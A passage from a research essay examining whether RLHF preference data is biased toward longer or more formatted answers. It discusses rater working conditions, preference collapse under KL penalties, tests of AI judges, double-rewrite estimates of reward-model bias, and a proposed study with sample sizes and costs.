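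Hiring experts doesn't avoid these problems. One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that people with and without advanced degrees now do the same tasks. Their report also says that Google used to encourage its raters to skip specialized answers they weren't qualified to judge, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood.

All this makes careless labels plausible, but neither report examined the labels. Time pressure could favor longer answers, if hurried raters take length as a sign of thoroughness, or shorter ones, if they prefer what is quicker to read.

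In a study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, crowdworkers judged only a few pairs each and had to explain their choices. They were indifferent to extra length but still favored structure. Better working conditions may therefore reduce the bias toward length more than the bias toward formatting. But the study had no comparison group working in a hurry, so the conditions may not explain the crowdworkers' indifference to length.

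### Raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that working conditions also affect labels through "rater state", meaning a rater's mood, attention and self-control while judging. They suspect that people who spend long periods with distressing material come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation and put off practical advice. If many raters work under the same strain, their labels will shift in the same direction.

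The paper contains evidence of the strain, but not of its effect on preference data. Researchers and journalists have documented repeated exposure to violent material, heavy workloads and little support among content moderators and people who label harmful text. The proposed effect on preference data might arise because the same people move between that work and preference work, or because some preference prompts are about abuse or suicide. Public sources don't show how often either happens, or whether it changes anyone's choices.

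The proposed pilot study would compare three successive training stages of one small open model, Tülu 3, on 200 prompts, to see whether the researchers' measures can detect an unusually validating style. The researchers say a positive result would not show that raters' strain had caused the style. Testing whether raters' preferences change with exposure would require records that only developers and their contractors have.

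If the hypothesis is right, ordinary checks would miss the problem. Developers usually test a reward model on labels they set aside during collection, and those labels would come from the same strained raters, so a model that had learned the shift would still score well. The remedy would be lighter workloads and better support, which employers have good reason to provide anyway.

### When training erases a minority

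Some of the distortion people attribute to preference data comes from the training method. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers, one preferred by 51% of people and the other by 49%. Even if the reward model captures this split perfectly, a language model trained only to maximize the reward will give the first answer every time, because its reward is slightly higher. Xiao and colleagues call this "preference collapse".

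The KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting point, only partly prevents this. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 51–49 split corresponds to a reward difference of ln(51/49), or 0.04. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the ideal solution described earlier leads to these results:

| Strength of the penalty (λ) | Chance of giving the majority's answer |
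|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 98% |
| No penalty | 100% |

A strong penalty preserves the split only because the starting model was neutral. If the starting model had given the majority's answer 90% of the time, the final model would still give it about 90% of the time with λ at 1. The penalty carries the starting model's bias into the final model, even when the reward model is perfect.

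Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for variety. An answer's bonus is minus the logarithm of its probability, so rarer answers get a larger bonus. The average reward plus bonus is highest when each answer's probability is proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward. For the two answers above, the ratio of the probabilities is exp(0.04), or 51 to 49, which is the same as the split among people.

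In practice, the bonus would encourage a model to produce some of the enormous number of possible nonsensical strings, so the researchers apply it only to text that resembles natural language. They tested the method on two small models, measuring the gap between what each model wrote and the preferences in the reward model. For Llama-2-7B, the gap was 2.23 with ordinary RLHF and 1.57 with this method. For OPT-1.3B, it was 1.16 and 0.68. The method is designed to close that gap, so the results show that it works as intended, but not that people like the answers better.

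The same mechanism could make a model almost never use a format that a minority prefers. An estimated 18% of annotators in Community Alignment preferred paragraphs to lists. If the other 82% preferred lists, and a developer trained a neutral model on perfectly accurate labels with λ at 0.1, the ideal solution would make a list nearly four million times as likely as paragraphs. Better raters or more data wouldn't change this, because the labels are already accurate. Typicality bias also reduces variety, but in that case the raters' own choices are part of the cause.

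For formatting, matching the split in readers' preferences may be worse than ignoring the minority. If 82% of readers prefer lists and 18% prefer paragraphs, a model that always writes lists pleases 82% of them, while one that writes lists 82% of the time, without knowing who is reading, pleases only about 70% (0.82² + 0.18²). Matching makes more sense when variety is useful, as in a list of story ideas or a summary of public opinion. To please both groups, a developer has to find out who wants what, either by tracking who gave each label or by letting users choose.

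## What evidence would establish or refute the claim

None of the studies above had crowdworkers, professional raters, ordinary people and AI judges all rate the same content-matched answers, and then trained models on the labels. Each premise needs its own evidence, and the easiest evidence to collect often can't show whether that premise is true.

| Premise | Supports it | Counts against it | Cannot decide it |
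|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Raters favor length or formatting when the content is equal | They choose the longer or formatted version of content-matched pairs clearly more than half the time | An equivalence test puts their rate close to 50% | Longer answers winning in ordinary votes |
| 2. The preference is a bias | They choose the favored style even when the answer is wrong, or when it doesn't help readers | Readers make better decisions with the version that raters prefer | Agreement between raters and AI judges |
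| 3. It holds in other groups | The public and professional raters show it on the same pairs | Those groups are close to indifferent | More votes from the same website |
| 4. It changes trained models | Ordinary labels produce a wordier or more formatted model that is no more useful than one trained on style-neutral labels | The two models write alike, or the wordier one is more useful | A reward model choosing the formatted answer in 90% of matched pairs |
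| 5. Neither more data nor known corrections remove it | The lean survives both | A correction removes it without making the model less accurate or useful | A correction that brings rankings closer to uncorrected human votes |

Length and formatting need separate tests. The crowdworkers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study were indifferent to extra length but liked structure, so the first premise could hold for formatting but not for length.

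A reward model can also turn a reasonable preference into a bias, as described earlier, and replacing the raters would not fix that.

### Why agreement with AI judges cannot decide it

Suppose the longer answer is better in 80 of 100 pairs. If human raters and an AI judge both recognize quality, they will choose the longer answer in those 80 pairs and agree on all 100. Now suppose the longer answer is better in only 20 pairs, but the raters and the judge both favor length and choose the longer answer in the same 80 pairs. The votes are identical in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires information from outside the votes, such as an answer key or a measure of how well readers did with each answer.

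More sophisticated measures of agreement have the same limitation. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test of whether an AI judge can replace human raters. It works as follows:

1. At least three people and the AI judge label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, for each item, how many of the others agree with that person and how many agree with the AI judge.
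3. The researcher calculates how often the judge matches the others at least as well as the person does (ρ_judge), and how often the person matches them at least as well as the judge does (ρ_person). Ties count towards both.
4. Because people cost more, the judge gets an allowance, ε. The suggested value is 0.1 against crowdworkers, 0.15 against trained annotators and 0.2 against experts. The judge beats the person if ρ_judge is significantly greater than ρ_person − ε.
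5. The researcher repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Without worked examples in their instructions, none of the six models that Calderon and colleagues tried passed as a replacement for experts in comparing chatbot conversations.

### How a biased judge passes

Suppose researchers pad one answer in each of 100 pairs with repetition, so that the shorter answer is always better. Three crowdworkers each choose the padded answer 80% of the time, independently of one another. The AI judge chooses it every time. When we set one worker aside, we can expect these results:

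| Worker set aside | Other two workers | Pairs | Who matches the others better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose longer | Any choices | 80.0 | Tie |
| Chose shorter | Both chose longer | 12.8 | AI judge |
| Chose shorter | One of each | 6.4 | Tie |
| Chose shorter | Both chose shorter | 0.8 | Worker |

The judge does at least as well as the worker in 99.2 of the 100 pairs, and the reverse is true in 87.2. The judge would be ahead even without the allowance, and the result is highly significant. The same holds for the other two workers. The judge therefore passes, even though it chose the worse answer in all 100 pairs.

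A judge that always chose the better, shorter answer would fail, because it would do at least as well as the worker in only 48.8 pairs, while the worker would do at least as well as the judge in 96.8. Both outcomes would be the same if the workers chose the longer answer 64% of the time, as AlpacaEval's crowdworkers did.

Calderon and colleagues prove that, under this test, the ideal judge for choices like these always predicts the raters' majority vote, so it copies any bias the majority has.

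In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) present a successor that doesn't need the same people to rate every item. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the AI judge's label and checks how much the agreement falls. They state that the test cannot detect errors that the judge shares with people. In one of their simulations, where people and the judge shared a bias, the test rejected nearly all the judges that made more random errors than people did. That result doesn't show that the test can detect the shared bias.

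The test works well where people are usually right. Omar and colleagues tried it on images with known labels, which people identified correctly 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. There is no comparable figure for how often people's preferences about length and formatting are right.

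In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) used the original test to check GPT-5-mini as a judge of persuasive writing. They recruited 288 people through Prolific, each of whom compared ten of 50 pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics. In 84% of cases, GPT-5-mini matched the other participants at least as well as the excluded person did. It agreed with the majority on 72% of pairs.

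GPT-5-mini's 84% should be compared with the roughly 66% that a judge choosing at random would score, because ties count in the judge's favor. Any two participants agreed only 56% of the time, which is what we would expect if each sided with the majority about 67% of the time. A random judge would therefore do worse than a participant only about a third of the time, when it opposed the majority and the participant didn't. GPT-5-mini clearly beat that baseline, but we can't tell from its score whether it and the participants were both drawn to longer arguments. The chance-corrected agreement among participants, 0.118, is also below the minimum of 0.2 that Omar and colleagues recommend for their version of the test.

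A model can pass Omar and colleagues' test with a mixed group of raters without agreeing with each part of that group, which matters for the third premise. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters, but only one of the four passed in each of 13 demographic groups.

### Estimating a feature's effect by rewriting

In the language of causal inference, content-matched pairs measure the average effect of a feature. For a reward model, the effect of length is

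effect = average of (reward of the long version − reward of the short version)

where the two versions are otherwise identical.

Reber and colleagues use the double rewriting described earlier to cancel the rewriter's side effects. To measure the effect of length, they have a language model lengthen a short answer and then shorten the result, or shorten a long answer and then lengthen it. They then subtract the reward of the short rewrite from that of the long rewrite, leaving out the original answer.

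Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, a feature that should have no effect. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One misspelled review beginning with "It" received a reward of −7.6. The reward rose to −5.6 when the model rewrote the review to begin with "Great", and stayed there when the model rewrote it again to begin with "It". Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect.

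As the researchers misspelled more words, the false effect grew in the single-rewrite estimate and in a simple comparison of average rewards, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

On several leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" in reward models may be mainly a product of the simple comparison. That is probably too strong as a generalization, because Bharadwaj and colleagues also compared two rewrites and found that their reward models scored the longer version higher in 60% of pairs.

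The same method works for people if raters choose between the two rewrites. The method depends on the rewriter making similar incidental changes in both directions, and some evidence suggests it may not. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had AI models grade rewrites from 1 to 10. With a simple request for a rewrite, one grader's scores averaged 9.4 for adding a feature and 8.0 for removing one. A more careful method narrowed the gap, with averages of 9.6 and 9.3. A study of length should therefore report results separately for originally short and originally long answers. If the results differ a lot, either the incidental changes aren't canceling out or length matters more for some answers than for others.

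### A study of raters and readers

A study that tested the first three premises together would need two sets of questions.

The first set would have 400 open-ended questions, such as requests for advice or explanation. A language model would write four versions of an answer to each: short and plain, short and formatted, long and plain, and long and formatted. All four would be rewrites, so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in all of them. Assistants who don't know the purpose of the study would list the claims in each version, and the researchers would replace any question whose four lists differed.

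The second set would have 200 questions with checkable answers, each paired with a correct response and a wrong one. In some pairs, both responses would be short and plain. In others, the wrong one would be longer or formatted. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) provides a suitable prompt for having a model make the rejected response about 50% longer, using redundant phrasing and examples that restate existing points but adding no new facts.

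Four groups would judge these answers:

| Group | Number | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 300 | An online platform |
| Expert contractors | 300 | Several companies that supply raters to AI developers |
| General public | 450 | A probability sample, for example from randomly chosen postal addresses |
| AI judges | 10 | Different developers, with each model judging every pair in both orders |

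In the first of two sessions, each person would read ten answers to checkable questions, one at a time, and decide whether to rely on each. Half the answers would be wrong, and their length and formatting would vary at random. In the second session, each person would choose between the two answers in each of 30 pairs. Ten pairs would differ in length, ten would differ in formatting, and ten would have one correct answer and one wrong one. No one would see the same question twice.

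The reading session comes first so that comparing styles doesn't influence how people read. Together, the sessions apply all three tests of bias to the same people. But the reading task covers only questions with checkable answers, so the study could not show whether preferring a longer bedtime story is unreasonable.

### Margins and sample sizes

The researchers would publish their margins before collecting any data. They could reasonably treat a group as indifferent if it chooses the longer or formatted version between 45% and 55% of the time. An equivalence test would need about 860 independent verdicts to have an 80% chance of showing this, if the group's true rate is 50%.

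Three hundred people judging ten length pairs each would give 3,000 verdicts, but these would not be independent. If the correlation is 0.2 between two verdicts by the same person and 0.1 between two verdicts on the same pair, the 3,000 are equivalent to about 870 independent verdicts, which is just enough. The public sample is larger because reweighting it to match the population would reduce precision somewhat. With these numbers, the study could also detect a difference of about six percentage points between two of the human groups.

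The checkable pairs would show whether style makes people choose wrong answers. If a group chose the wrong answer 30% of the time when both answers were short and plain, the study could detect an increase to about 36% when the wrong one was longer or formatted. In the reading session, the three human groups would make 10,500 decisions in total, enough to detect a change of about three percentage points in how often people decide correctly, or to show that any change is smaller than that.

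Even a five-point lean could matter in training, because by the earlier arithmetic it could raise the odds of the favored answer about sevenfold when λ is 0.1. A margin of two points would be safer but would require about six times as many independent verdicts. Even if the rater study shows that a preference is small, researchers would still have to train a model to show that it is harmless.

Expert contractors who work for the same company follow the same guidelines, so their errors may be similar. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between two raters in a group is 0.1, their labels are only as informative as about 48 independent ones. Hiring all 300 contractors from one company could therefore give a precise estimate for that company but a poor one for the industry. Their time would be fairly cheap. At three minutes per task,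 each would work for two hours, so at $50 an hour all 300 would cost $30,000 before the companies' fees.

### Two reward models

Testing the fourth premise requires a training experiment, and there are precedents on a suitable scale. *DynaCF* (2026) trained reward models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on Nvidia's HelpSteer3 data, adding versions of the answers with altered surface features. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained ordinary and modified reward models on the same 70,000 pairs. The modified version took into account how well an answer reflected what the prompt had asked for, and its accuracy on the RewardBench test was 86.8%, compared with 83.2% for the ordinary version. Both projects reused existing labels, so neither shows what raters would have chosen if the answers had been in the same style.

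To find out, researchers could collect 40,000 ordinary pairs of answers and have a language model rewrite every answer in plain prose, keeping all its claims but removing repetition. A random half of the raters would label the original pairs, and the other half the rewritten ones. One label per version of each pair would be enough, since random errors largely average out over so many pairs. At three minutes each, the 80,000 labels would take 4,000 hours and cost about $200,000 at $50 an hour.

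Both reward models should then train on the *original* answers, one with the ordinary labels and the other with the labels from the rewritten pairs, so that only the labels differ. If the second model trained on the rewritten answers, its training data would contain no headings or bullet points, and its scores for formatted answers would be unreliable. A third reward model, trained on a fresh set of ordinary labels, would show how much two models can differ just because different people did the labeling.

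The researchers would next train copies of the same language model against each reward model, with the same λ and several runs of each, because results vary between runs. They would compare the finished models in three ways:

- **Style:** how long the answers are, and how many headings, lists and bold phrases they contain.
- **Accuracy:** performance on 2,000 questions with known answers. If one model is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the questions, this is enough to detect a difference of about three points.
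- **Usefulness:** how well 1,000 new readers do on ten tasks each, using answers from one model for half of them and from the other model for the rest. This could also detect a difference of about three points.

A vote on which model people prefer should not decide whether rater biases compromise preference data. If raters are biased towards formatting, they will tend to vote for the model that learned that bias.

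If models trained on ordinary labels gave longer or more formatted answers that were no more accurate or useful, the fourth premise would be true for the models tested. If readers did better with those answers, the raters' preference would look more like good judgment. The second result is quite possible for formatting, because a model cannot learn from labels on plain prose that a recipe works better as numbered steps.

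To test the fifth premise, the researchers could train each reward model on a quarter, a half and all of its pairs. If the reward for extra length or formatting on content-matched answers doesn't shrink as the data grows, more data isn't the solution. But the strongest result for the fourth premise would count against the rest of the fifth, because to show that ordinary labels had made a model worse, the researchers would have to train a better one on style-neutral labels, and so would have found a correction that works.

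### What only a developer could test

Academic researchers with enough funding could run all of this with small open models. They could also hire contractors through the same companies that large developers use. But they could not reproduce those developers' private guidelines or test the labels behind an existing commercial model.

A developer could give the content-matched pairs to its own raters, under its own guidelines, as part of their normal work. It could also check whether the same lean appears in its past labels, and whether it differs between teams or changed when the guidelines changed. Only a developer could repeat the training experiment on its largest models with the penalty it actually uses.

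A developer could run a useful, inexpensive test by putting double rewrites through its private reward model and publishing the average rewards for extra length, for formatting and for correctness. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. Longer answers would cost more, but the developer would not have to release any labels or model weights.
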